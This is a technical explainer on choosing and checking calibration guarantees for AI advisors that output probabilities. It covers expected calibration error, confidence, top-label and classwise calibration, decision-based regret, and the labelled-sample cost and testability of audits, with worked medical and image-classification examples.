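# Choosing and verifying a calibration guarantee for an AI advisor

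## From a probability to an action: what the user needs from the advisor

A probability forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. The idea comes from weather forecasting and statistics. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) described the usual plot of the long-run share of rainy days against each stated probability, where a well-calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal. Calibration now matters for AI because many AI systems output probabilities that a doctor, a company or another program acts on. A skin-lesion classifier assigns a probability to each diagnosis, and "decision models", a recent kind of AI service, assign one to each option in a request.

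The user of such an advisor has to decide whether to treat these numbers as real probabilities when choosing what to do.

### Forecasts, cost tables and the best response

Suppose that a case can turn out in k ways, called classes. For each case the advisor outputs a forecast, a list of k probabilities that add up to 1, and the user then picks an action. A cost table gives the loss or gain for every pair of action and outcome. (Papers call it a loss function, or a utility function when higher is better.) A user who takes the forecast as true can compute the expected loss of each action by weighting its possible losses by the forecast probabilities. The action with the lowest expected loss is the best response:

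b(f) = the action a for which Σⱼ fⱼ · ℓ(j, a) is smallest

Here fⱼ is the probability that the forecast f assigns to class j, and ℓ(j, a) is the loss from action a when class j occurs.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a rainy day has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so this user carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more. Someone planning an outdoor party has different losses, and therefore a different threshold for acting on the same forecast.

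The maker of the advisor often doesn't know any of these tables. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that offers one skin-disease model to many healthcare providers. Providers have different treatments available, and each provider's costs can change over time. The providers need an assurance about the probabilities that holds under their own costs, whatever objective the company used in training.

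### Calibration for a yes-or-no event

Take a single event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and let p be the stated probability. The advisor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever states,

P(y = 1 | p = v) = v

Real advisors miss this by some amount. The most common measure of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the true frequency given that probability:

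ECE = E | P(y = 1 | p) − p |

If the advisor states only a few distinct values, the expected calibration error (ECE) is a simple sum. If it states the value qᵢ in nᵢ of T cases, and the event happens in mᵢ of those, then ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/T) · |qᵢ − mᵢ/nᵢ|. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), the advisor states 0.4 in half the cases, where the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 in the other half, where it is 0.8. Both gaps are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

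*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.088 to 0.098 for three current decision models. These values are computed only from the probability of the top answer, sorted into 15 equal-width bins. Many advisors rarely state the same probability twice, and binning is one way to handle this.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

An advisor that assigns every case the overall frequency of the event is perfectly calibrated, because the one probability it uses is right on average. But that probability gives the user no way to tell one case from another.

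Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration is therefore the wrong test of expertise, because a forecaster can make its calibration error as small as it likes. They recommend the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which splits into two parts. Write c(p) for the true frequency among cases with stated probability p:

E (p − y)² = E (p − c(p))² + E c(p)(1 − c(p))

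The first term on the right measures calibration. The second, called refinement, is small only if the forecaster sorts cases into groups whose members mostly turn out alike. Foster and Hart imagine weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster knows the pattern and gives a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25, all of it refinement.

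A smaller calibration error is not a reason to prefer one advisor to another. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated. The second is slightly miscalibrated. It correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99 days in 100, and on the remaining days it gives 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when the true frequency is 49%. No user does worse with the second forecaster than with the first, whatever loss each action brings in rain or dry weather, and many do far better.

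### Accurate loss estimation and no regret

What a user wants from the probabilities comes down to two properties, which Zhao and colleagues state separately. One is accurate loss estimation:

E Σⱼ fⱼ · ℓ(j, b(f)) = E ℓ(y, b(f))

The left side is the average loss the user computes from the forecasts before any outcome is known, and the right side is the average loss that occurs. Zhao and colleagues point out that outcomes often arrive late or never, as when a hospital cannot follow up all its patients, so the computed figure may be the only one the user ever has.

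The other property is the absence of regret:

E ℓ(y, b(f)) ≤ E ℓ(y, r(f)) for every rule r in a stated set

A rule here is any fixed way of turning forecasts into actions. If some rule r in the set has a lower average loss than the best response, the difference is the user's regret. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two properties "no surprises" and "no regrets". For a yes-or-no event, perfect calibration gives every user both, whatever losses they assign to each action and outcome.

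By construction, the best response has the lowest computed loss of all rules. If computed and actual losses agree for the best response and for every rule in the set, then no rule in the set has a lower actual loss than the best response. The agreement has to cover the rules the user does not follow, because otherwise one of them could have a lower actual loss than the best response.

Hu and Wu's advisor shows that a user can choose the best actions while misjudging their payoff. Suppose the user gains 1 for matching the weather (umbrella on a rainy day, none on a dry day) and 0 otherwise, so the user should carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.5. The advisor forecasts 0.4 and 0.6, but the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. The user therefore expects an average gain of 0.6 and actually gets 0.8. No other rule would have done better, so the ECE of 0.2 does not reduce the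 user's payoff. In general, as Hu and Wu note, miscalibration reduces the payoff by at most twice the ECE when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

For the other direction, suppose an advisor states 0.6 in half the cases and 0.2 in the rest. The event happens 40% of the time when the forecast is 0.6 and never when it is 0.2. From the forecasts, the same user computes gains of 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.7. The actual gains are 0.4 and 1, which also average 0.7. The user's estimate of the average gain is exact, but leaving the umbrella at home when the forecast is 0.6 would raise the actual average by 0.1, to 0.8.

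A user deciding whether to rely on an advisor at all most needs a reliable estimate. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) puts reliable estimates ahead of optimal decisions, so that users can recognise a poor prospect instead of being misled by optimistic forecasts. A user who has to act either way has more reason to care about regret.

### A running example with three conditions

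A hypothetical medical advisor distinguishes three conditions, A, B and C, and gives six different forecasts equally often. Treating with a drug yields 1 for a patient with A, −1 for a patient with B and 0 for a patient with C. Not treating always yields 0. The expected gain from treating is the probability of A minus the probability of B, so the best response is to treat whenever the forecast gives A a higher probability than B.

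| Forecast (A, B, C) | True frequencies (A, B, C) | Computed gain from treating | Actual gain from treating | Best response | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (.5, .3, .2) | (.3, .5, .2) | +0.2 | −0.2 | treat | do not treat |
| (.2, .5, .3) | (0, .7, .3) | −0.3 | −0.7 | do not treat | do not treat |
| (.3, .2, .5) | (.1, .4, .5) | +0.1 | −0.3 | treat | do not treat |
| (.5, .2, .3) | (.7, 0, .3) | +0.3 | +0.7 | treat | treat |
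| (.3, .5, .2) | (.5, .3, .2) | −0.2 | +0.2 | do not treat | treat |
| (.2, .3, .5) | (.4, .1, .5) | −0.1 | +0.3 | do not treat | treat |

The user treats on three of the six forecasts and computes an average gain of (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/6 = 0.10 per case. The actual gain is (−0.2 − 0.3 + 0.7)/6 = 0.033. Someone who knew the true frequency behind each forecast would treat on a different three and gain (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3)/6 = 0.20. So the user overestimates the gain threefold and has a regret of 0.20 − 0.033 = 0.167 per case.

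Overall, each condition accounts for a third of the cases, and a user without a forecast can do no better than 0. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal as how much better a rational user can do with it than with the overall frequencies alone. By that measure, these forecasts are worth 0.20 to a user who knows how to read them, and a user who takes them at face value gets a sixth of that. An advisor that gave (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to everybody would be perfectly calibrated, and the user would have an accurate estimate and no regret, but would gain nothing from the forecasts.

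The size of the regret depends on which rules the comparison allows. Zhao and colleagues compare a user's best response only with the best responses for other cost tables in a stated family. With two actions, each such rule is a straight cut through the space of forecasts. No straight cut separates the three forecasts on which the user should treat from the three on which the user should not, because both groups have the same average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The user can gain at most 0.117 by using another table's rule, for instance by acting as if every treatment had an extra cost of 0.25 and so treating only on (.5, .2, .3). Against these rules the regret is 0.083, half the regret against all rules.

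### Averages promise nothing about one patient

All these figures are averages over cases. A user who treats on the forecast (.3, .2, .5) expects a small gain, but those patients lose 0.3 on average, whatever the average over all patients is. Perfect calibration would correct the figure for each group of patients with the same forecast, but not for each individual. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that the best response to a fully calibrated forecast is optimal on average among rules that use only the forecast, though it may be the wrong action for a particular observation.

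Data cannot supply the missing guarantee. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that one can measure how often an outcome occurs in a large enough group, but not its probability for one person. Each person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the group that matches the person in every respect is too small to measure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies the problem to risk scores. It argues that calibration within one grouping of people does not settle what a score means for a particular person, because another grouping would place that person among different people.

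The same forecast can also describe very different situations. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) consider a model that predicts how people feel in front of a Van Gogh painting and gives contentment and sadness 50% each. The forecast is calibrated whether half the viewers are sure to feel content and the other half sure to feel sad, or every viewer is torn between the two. When viewers are divided, it helps to ask how a viewer interprets the painting, while a viewer who is torn may need more evidence to settle on an answer.

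One bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who judges from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. The judgement is sound given what the photograph shows, even though the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

### What to write down before choosing a guarantee

The available guarantees differ in what they cover. Confidence calibration covers the probability of the top answer, and top-label calibration does so separately for each predicted class. Classwise calibration covers the probability of each class, while canonical calibration covers the whole forecast. Decision calibration covers the losses that a family of users computes, and utility calibration covers the gains under a stated utility. Outcome indistinguishability covers every test in a stated family, and multicalibration covers every group in a stated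 collection. A few facts about the intended use narrow the choice.

The choice of guarantee starts with the exact number the user acts on. This means specifying the interface that produces the number, as well as whether it is the top probability, the probability of one class or the whole forecast. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) asked Jev, a commercial decision model, about an event whose exact probability was 0.694. Its yes-or-no interface returned 0.84 and its multiple-choice interface returned 0.97. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and deferring a loss of 0.10, a program should answer only at 0.90 or above. It therefore defers at 0.84, with a loss of 0.10, and answers at 0.97, with an expected loss of about 0.306. The choice of interface changed the action in 32.8% of 1,000 such problems. A guarantee checked on one interface does not carry over to the other.

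The number of actions matters because it limits how finely the user can respond to the forecast. Canonical calibration protects users with any number of actions, but Zhao and colleagues found that the number of labelled cases it requires grows exponentially with the number of classes. If the guarantee only has to protect users who choose among a bounded number of actions, the number of cases required grows polynomially with the number of classes.

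If the cost table is known, the check can be even narrower. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) recommends that an audit for a few known decisions examine only the quantities those decisions require. For the drug above, the auditor would compare the computed gains from treatment with the actual gains, and would choose this comparison before looking at the audit sample.

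Hullman and colleagues stress that a calibrated probability is safe to follow directly only when the user has no relevant information that the advisor lacks. A doctor who has examined a patient may do worse by deferring to a model that uses only the patient's record, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on records.

The last fact is whether an earlier step selects the cases that reach the user. Suppose 100 cases have a calibrated forecast of 0.6, and a screening step with access to an extra test removes 30 of the 60 positives. The true frequency among the remaining 70 cases is 43%, but their forecast is still 0.6. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, measured this effect in a live advertising system at Microsoft. The ECE of its relevance scores rose from between 0.016 and 0.019 at the model's output to about 0.08 after filtering, with no change to the model.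 The miscalibration comes from selecting on information that predicts the outcome beyond what the score already predicts; selecting on a calibrated score alone does not cause it. Refitting the probabilities on cases that had passed the filter reduced the error at that point by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. An audit should likewise draw its labelled cases from those that reach the user.

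## When the user looks only at the top answer or at one class

Many users act on a single number from the forecast. A program that sorts support tickets reads the most likely category and its probability, while a skin clinic may read only the probability of melanoma. For these users, a guarantee about that one number can be enough, and it is much easier to check than one about the whole forecast.

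### Confidence calibration and top-label calibration

Write t for the top answer, meaning the class with the highest probability in the forecast, and p for that probability. An advisor has confidence calibration if, for every value of p that it states,

P(y = t | p) = p

So among all cases with a top probability of 80%, the top answer is right 80% of the time, whatever that answer is. Top-label calibration requires the same agreement for each top answer separately:

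P(y = t | p, t) = p

Suppose an advisor always gives its top answer a probability of 0.8. In half the cases the top answer is A, which is right 90% of the time, and in the other half it is B, which is right 70% of the time. Overall the top answer is right 80% of the time, so the advisor has perfect confidence calibration, but it fails top-label calibration for both answers.

Each condition has its own expected calibration error:

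confidence ECE = E | P(y = t | p) − p |

top-label ECE = E | P(y = t | p, t) − p |

Here the pooled ECE is 0 and the top-label ECE is 0.1. The top-label ECE is always at least as large as the pooled ECE, because pooling lets an overstatement for one answer cancel an understatement for another.

The names of these conditions can mislead anyone who reads a specification. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, found "a perplexing variety of names" for them. Confidence calibration was first called "perfect calibration", and some papers call it top-label calibration. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) uses "top-label calibration" for the pooled condition, but warns that cases with the same confidence may differ in reliability from one predicted label to another. A contract should therefore state the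 formula as well as the name.

### The case for conditioning on the answer

The stricter condition comes from Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. They imagine a patient who is told that disease D is the most likely diagnosis, with probability 0.6. If the advisor has only confidence calibration, the patient can conclude that 60% of the people told "60%" have the disease named to them. But the patient wants to know what fraction of the people told "D, 60%" have D. In an extreme example, the advisor names one disease to half the patients and another to the rest, always with probability 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right, so the confidence ECE is 0 but the top-label ECE is 0.4.

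Gupta and Ramdas found a milder form of this when they tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among images with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 nearly matched the overall accuracy, but predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time and predictions of another about 90%. Across four classifiers, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE. Part of that difference may be sampling noise, because about 800 of the 10,000 test images had a top probability below 0.9, and splitting them by class and confidence leaves around ten images per group.

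Their principle is that a guarantee should condition on everything the user is told. This leads to top-label calibration if the advisor reports only an answer and its probability, and to canonical calibration, which is far harder to check, if it reports the whole forecast. So top-label calibration is a compromise for any user who also sees the other probabilities.

### Answering or abstaining at a fixed price

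Confidence calibration serves a user who either gives an answer or declines to. Let a right answer have a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and abstaining a loss of β, whatever the classes involved. According to the forecast, answering with class j has an expected loss of 1 − fⱼ. This is smallest for the top answer, where it equals 1 − p. Abstaining has a loss of β. The best response is therefore:

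give the top answer if p > 1 − β, and otherwise abstain

Over the cases the user answers, the computed loss is the average of 1 − p and the actual loss is the share of wrong answers. Confidence calibration makes the two equal at every value of p, and so also over all cases above any threshold. Zhao and colleagues also prove, as part of a theorem that covers several guarantees, that the advisor has confidence calibration if computed and actual losses agree for these users at every value of β. If the losses agree above each of two nearby thresholds, they must also agree on the cases between them, so the stated probability there must match the accuracy.

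The guarantee depends on the user treating all answers alike. Suppose the advisor always states 0.8 and abstaining has a loss of 0.25. The user answers every case and correctly expects a loss of 0.2, since the actual loss is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. But a user who abstained whenever the top answer was B would have a loss of (0.1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.175. Confidence calibration does not rule out this regret, because it protects only against regret relative to rules that depend on p alone.

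The estimate itself is wrong when errors on A and B have different losses. If a wrong A has a loss of 1, a wrong B has a loss of 2, and the user must answer, the computed loss is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30, but the actual loss is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. An advisor with top-label calibration would state 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, which would correct the estimate and also lead the first user to abstain on B. Top-label calibration is therefore the right guarantee to request for a user who either gives the top answer or abstains, and whose losses depend on which answer it is.

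Even top-label calibration guarantees nothing about the classes below the top one. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) considers a forecast of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and points out that confidence calibration promises only that a top answer stated at 40% is right 40% of the time. Resin and colleagues show how little this can help a user. Suppose an advisor forecasts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in every case, while the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Both confidence and top-label calibration hold, because the top answer is right exactly as often as stated. But the second class occurs more often, so a user who wants to be right as often as possible should name it instead.

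To catch this failure, Resin and colleagues propose a further condition, modal calibration. It requires that, among cases with the same top answer, that answer is the most frequent outcome. When no forecast has a tie for first place, an auditor can check this from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each outcome follows each top answer.

### Watching one class

A clinic that screens for melanoma may order a biopsy at a probability of 30%, even when a harmless mole is the likelier diagnosis. It needs the melanoma probability to be right whether or not melanoma is the top answer. Classwise calibration covers this:

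P(y = j | fⱼ) = fⱼ for every class j

Zhao and colleagues identify the users it serves. Such a user watches one class j and can raise an alarm, dismiss the case or refer it to someone else. Let referral have a loss of 1, a false alarm a loss of g and a miss a loss of m, with g and m both above 1. From the forecast, the expected loss is g(1 − fⱼ) for an alarm and m·fⱼ for a dismissal. Comparing these with each other and with 1 gives the best response:

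raise an alarm if fⱼ > max(1 − 1/g, g/(g + m))

dismiss if fⱼ < min(1/m, g/(g + m))

refer the case otherwise

Suppose a website removes harmful posts, with a loss of 2 for each wrongful removal and 8 for each harmful post it misses. It should remove a post when the probability of harm is above 0.5, leave it up when the probability is below 0.125, and send anything in between to a human reviewer. This rule and the resulting losses depend on the probability of only one class, so classwise calibration lets the website compute its average loss exactly. The converse also holds, as with abstention. If every such user computes the loss correctly for every class, the advisor has classwise calibration.

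A good pooled score can hide errors that matter to this website. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven sets of examples, where about half the examples were harmful. Of the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE for the probability of its chosen answer (0.127). But it also missed 54% of the harmful items, the most of the five, and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, those rates imply that it was right about 82% of the time when it flagged an item and about 63% of the time when it did not. The ECE pools both kinds of decision, but a website that leaves unflagged posts online depends mainly on the decisions not to flag.

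Hu also breaks the ECE down by whether an item was truly harmful. This helps diagnose a model, but it is neither top-label nor classwise calibration, because nobody knows the true class when deciding. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, distinguishes the two kinds of breakdown and proposes a measure that groups cases by predicted gender. For its models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the error for "female" fell markedly while the error for "male" rose.

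### Which guarantee implies which

An advisor with classwise calibration does not necessarily have confidence calibration. A reader could easily infer otherwise from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text that ranks confidence calibration as the weakest guarantee, classwise calibration as stronger, and joint calibration of all classes (canonical calibration) as the strongest. Resin and colleagues show that canonical calibration implies both top-label and classwise calibration, and that top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. No other implication holds among these four conditions.

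Three equally common forecasts are enough to show the gap:

| Forecast (classes 1, 2, 3) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (.4, .3, .3) | (.5, .3, .2) |
| (.4, .6, 0) | (.3, .7, 0) |
| (.1, .6, .3) | (.1, .5, .4) |

The advisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows. Class 1 occurs in 50% of cases in the first row and 30% in the second, which averages 40%. Every other pair of class and probability also matches, so the advisor has classwise calibration. But 0.4 is the top probability only in the first row, where the top answer is right half the time. A user who answers or abstains according to the top probability would underestimate the advisor there. With other numbers, the same mechanism produces overconfidence, so a classwise certificate is no substitute for a check on top answers when the user acts on the top answer.

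### The medical advisor passes both checks

The hypothetical medical advisor for conditions A, B and C leads the drug user to expect three times the gain that actually occurs. It nevertheless satisfies top-label and classwise calibration exactly. Each condition gets each of the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in two of the six forecasts:

| Condition | Stated probability | True frequencies in the two forecasts | Average |
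|---|---|---|---|
| A | .5 | .3 and .7 | .5 |
| A | .3 | .1 and .5 | .3 |
| A | .2 | 0 and .4 | .2 |
| B | .5 | .7 and .3 | .5 |
| B | .3 | .5 and .1 | .3 |
| B | .2 | .4 and 0 | .2 |
| C | .5 | .5 and .5 | .5 |
| C | .3 | .3 and .3 | .3 |
| C | .2 | .2 and .2 | .2 |

Every average equals the stated probability, so classwise calibration holds. The top probability is always 0.5, so the three rows with 0.5 also establish top-label calibration, which implies confidence calibration.

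The user deciding whether to treat with the drug is misled because the errors cancel between forecasts that call for different actions. When the stated probability of A is 0.3, its true frequency is 0.1 for the forecast (.3, .2, .5) and 0.5 for (.3, .5, .2). Classwise calibration checks only the average of the two, which matches the stated 0.3. But the user treats only on the first, where A is rarer than stated. Over the three forecasts on which the user treats, the drug looks better than it is because A is overstated (0.43 on average, against a true frequency of 0.37) and B is understated (0.23 against 0.30).

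The same certificate would be sound for a drug that yields 1 for a patient with A and −0.5 for anyone else, because that drug's expected gain depends only on the probability of A. The best response is to treat when that probability is above 1/3, so the user treats on both (.5, .3, .2) and (.5, .2, .3) and computes a gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per treated patient. The actual gains are −0.05 and 0.55, which also average 0.25. The certificate is misleading for the first drug because that drug's gain depends on two probabilities.

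*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) contains an earlier example like the medical advisor, a three-class model that satisfies confidence and classwise calibration but is not canonically calibrated. Resin and colleagues list that model as also satisfying top-label and modal calibration.

### Cat or dog

Users often care about a group of classes. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, consider an image classifier with separate classes for cats and dogs and a user who wants to know whether the picture shows an animal. The natural estimate is the sum of the cat and dog probabilities, but they point out that this sum can be far from calibrated even when each class is calibrated on its own.

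Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs, cars and buses. It gives six forecasts equally often, one for each pair of classes. Each forecast assigns a probability of 0.4 to each class in the pair and 0.1 to each of the other two.

| Pair with 0.4 each | True frequency of each class in the pair | True frequency of each other class | Stated "cat or dog" | Actual "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
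| cat, dog | .3 | .2 | .8 | .6 |
| car, bus | .3 | .2 | .2 | .4 |
| cat, car | .5 | 0 | .5 | .5 |
| dog, bus | .5 | 0 | .5 | .5 |
| cat, bus | .4 | .1 | .5 | .5 |
| dog, car | .4 | .1 | .5 | .5 |

The classifier is calibrated for each class. When it gives "cat" a probability of 40%, the true frequency is 30%, 50% or 40%, which averages 40%. When it gives "cat" 10%, the true frequency is 20%, 0% or 10%, which averages 10%. The same holds for the other three classes. But when the classifier gives cat and dog a total of 80%, the picture shows one of them only 60% of the time.

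Suppose a photo service files pictures under "animals", with a loss of 3 for each wrong filing and 1 for each animal it leaves out. It should file a picture when the probability of an animal is above 0.75, so it files pictures with a stated probability of 0.8, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per picture. But only 60% of these pictures show animals, so the actual loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per picture. Leaving them out would have had a loss of 0.6 per picture.

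Checks on the top answer may miss the problem too. Every forecast here has two classes tied for first. If the classifier picks one at random, each top answer is right 40% of the time, as stated, so top-label calibration holds. Resin and colleagues instead treat tied classes as a single answer with their combined probability. Under that rule, the tied pair is right 80% of the time overall, so confidence calibration holds. But the answer "cat or dog" is right only 60% of the time, so it fails the top-label check.

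A user who knows the group in advance, for example "cat or dog", can treat it as one class and check the summed probability directly. This doesn't work for users whose groups are unknown, because k classes form 2ᵏ possible groups.

### Turning each guarantee into yes-or-no checks

The guarantees in this family are easy to verify because each breaks down into claims about yes-or-no events. Gupta and Ramdas call this a multiclass-to-binary reduction. An auditor picks the event and the stated probability, selects the relevant cases, and applies any method for checking the calibration of a single yes-or-no probability.

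| Guarantee | Event | Stated probability | Cases in each check | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the top answer is right | p | all | 1 |
| Top-label | the top answer is right | p | those with the same top answer | k |
| Classwise | class j occurs | fⱼ | all | k |

The scheme also works for a doctor who reads the three most likely diagnoses. The auditor checks the first, second and third answers separately, and can also split each check by diagnosis. Canonical calibration does not fit the scheme because it conditions on all k probabilities at once.

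The same split can be used to repair an advisor's calibration. Gupta and Ramdas use histogram binning, which sorts labelled cases by stated probability, cuts them into groups of equal size, and replaces the probability in each group with the frequency observed there. They do this once on the pooled cases for confidence calibration, and separately for each top answer for top-label calibration. Neither procedure changes the top answer, so accuracy stays the same.

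For classwise calibration, the method repairs each class separately, so the k probabilities may not add up to 1 afterward. Most earlier work rescaled them so that they did, but the mathematical guarantee for the repaired probabilities no longer holds after rescaling. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the classwise ECE (the average of the k separate errors) was 0.0046 before the repair, 0.0028 after it, and 0.0050 after repair and rescaling. A user who watches one class can use the unscaled probabilities, but someone who compares treatments across several conditions needs probabilities that add up to 1.

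*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* objects that all such reductions make assumptions about how the user will use the forecast. The drug and photo service examples support this objection. It is weaker when the user can name the event that matters, because the auditor can then check that event.

### What the checks cost in labelled cases

Checking confidence calibration takes one reliability diagram, a plot of the true frequency against the stated probability. According to Resin and colleagues, checking top-label or classwise calibration takes at least k diagrams for k classes. Sorting the probabilities into bins biases the estimate of calibration.

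Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, 185 labelled cases are enough to estimate one frequency to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If there are 100 possible top answers, an auditor who wants all 100 estimates to be that accurate together, still with 95% confidence, must hold each to a failure rate of 0.05%. This takes 415 cases per answer, or 41,500 cases for a single stated probability, even if every answer comes up equally often.

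Some classes are rarely the top answer. In Gupta and Ramdas's experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one class was the top answer for only 31 of the 5,000 labelled images used to recalibrate the probabilities. Top-label histogram binning raised ResNet-50's top-label ECE on this dataset from 0.118 to 0.143, which they attribute to the rare classes. In a forest-cover dataset with 40,671 labelled cases, one class had 183. Gupta and Ramdas expect the method to compete with alternatives when at least 200 cases per class are available.

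Classwise checks ease the shortage of data because they use every labelled case for every class, but they help less for a rare class at high probabilities. The advisor gives such a class a probability near zero in most cases, so a large sample may contain only a handful with a probability at the level where the user would raise an alarm.

An auditor can choose which cases to label based on the forecast, for example by labelling extra cases where the top answer is a rare one. The top-label check for that answer stays valid because it uses only cases with that top answer. Choosing cases by their true outcome would distort the frequencies.

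The final figure also needs care, because an average over many classes can look excellent while one class is badly wrong. The usual classwise ECE is

classwise ECE = (1/k) Σⱼ E | P(y = j | fⱼ) − fⱼ |

With 100 classes, an average error of 0.2 in one class and none elsewhere gives a classwise ECE of 0.002. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had a classwise ECE of 0.0022 but a top-label ECE of 0.118, largely because the model gives most of the 100 classes a probability near zero for a typical image, which leaves little room for error. Some versions weight each class by its frequency, which gives a rare disease even less weight.

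Small differences in the average can therefore matter. In one comparison in *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019), the classwise ECE was 0.1857 after temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores by one number, and 0.1795 after Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method. A statistical test firmly rejected classwise calibration after temperature scaling (p < 0.0001), but after Dirichlet calibration the result depended on the chosen significance level (p = 0.016). Pooling over tasks can hide larger gaps, as averaging over classes can. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined forecasts of whether AI agents would succeed or fail. After a correction for base rates, the pooled gaps were 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure, but three combinations of target and forecast type had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142.

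An auditor can report the largest calibration gap for any combination of top answer and stated probability. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this gap was 0.315, while the top-label ECE was 0.025. Top-label histogram binning reduced the largest gap to 0.107. The largest gap often comes from a group with very few cases, so the auditor should also report the number of cases in that group. If a few classes account for most of the user's losses, it is better to name them before sampling and report the error for each one separately.

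## Estimating the error of one probability from a labelled sample

For a yes-or-no event, the expected calibration error (ECE) is easy to compute if the advisor states only a few distinct probabilities, but many advisors almost never repeat one. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, ask that an error measure be testable, meaning that an auditor can estimate it reliably from a finite labelled sample, and actionable, meaning that a small value limits the harm to users who act on the forecasts. For advisors with continuous outputs, the ECE is actionable but not testable.

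### A perfect advisor can look badly calibrated

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, illustrate the problem with a perfectly calibrated advisor whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in the sample is different, so each has only one outcome. The observed frequency at each forecast is therefore 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the forecast. The true ECE is 0, but an ECE computed directly from the sample averages about 0.48, however many cases the auditor labels.

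Regret behaves the same way. If a user reports a number a and receives a payoff of 1 − (a − y)², the best response is to report p itself. In hindsight, a rule that maps each stated probability to the outcome that followed it gets the maximum payoff of 1. The user's regret against this rule is the average of (p − y)², which is never below 1/9 and is typically about 0.24. More labels don't reduce this regret, because each new case has a new stated probability that the rule can map to its outcome.

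*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any estimator of the squared ECE, E (c(p) − p)², where c(p) is the true frequency among cases with stated probability p. If forecasts can take every value in some interval around a number v, then any estimator has an average error of at least v(1 − v)/2 on some population of cases, whatever the sample size. At v = 1/2, this bound is 0.125.

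Two advisors that only state values very close to 1/2 show why. For the first, every outcome is a fair coin flip. For the second, the exact value stated determines the outcome: half the values always get "yes" and the rest always get "no", in no pattern. The squared ECE is about 0 for the first advisor and about 1/4 for the second. But a sample in which no value repeats looks the same for both, so any estimate made from it must be off by at least 1/8 for one of them.

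Rossellini and colleagues prove a related limit on repairing an advisor by fitting it to n labelled cases. If a procedure guarantees a low ECE for every possible population, then where outcomes are uncertain it must usually return an advisor that uses at most n² distinct values for most of its forecasts. Logistic regression and other methods whose output varies continuously therefore cannot have this guarantee.

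### How the number of bins changes the answer

With binning, the usual remedy, the answer depends on the number of bins, and it can be wrong in either direction.

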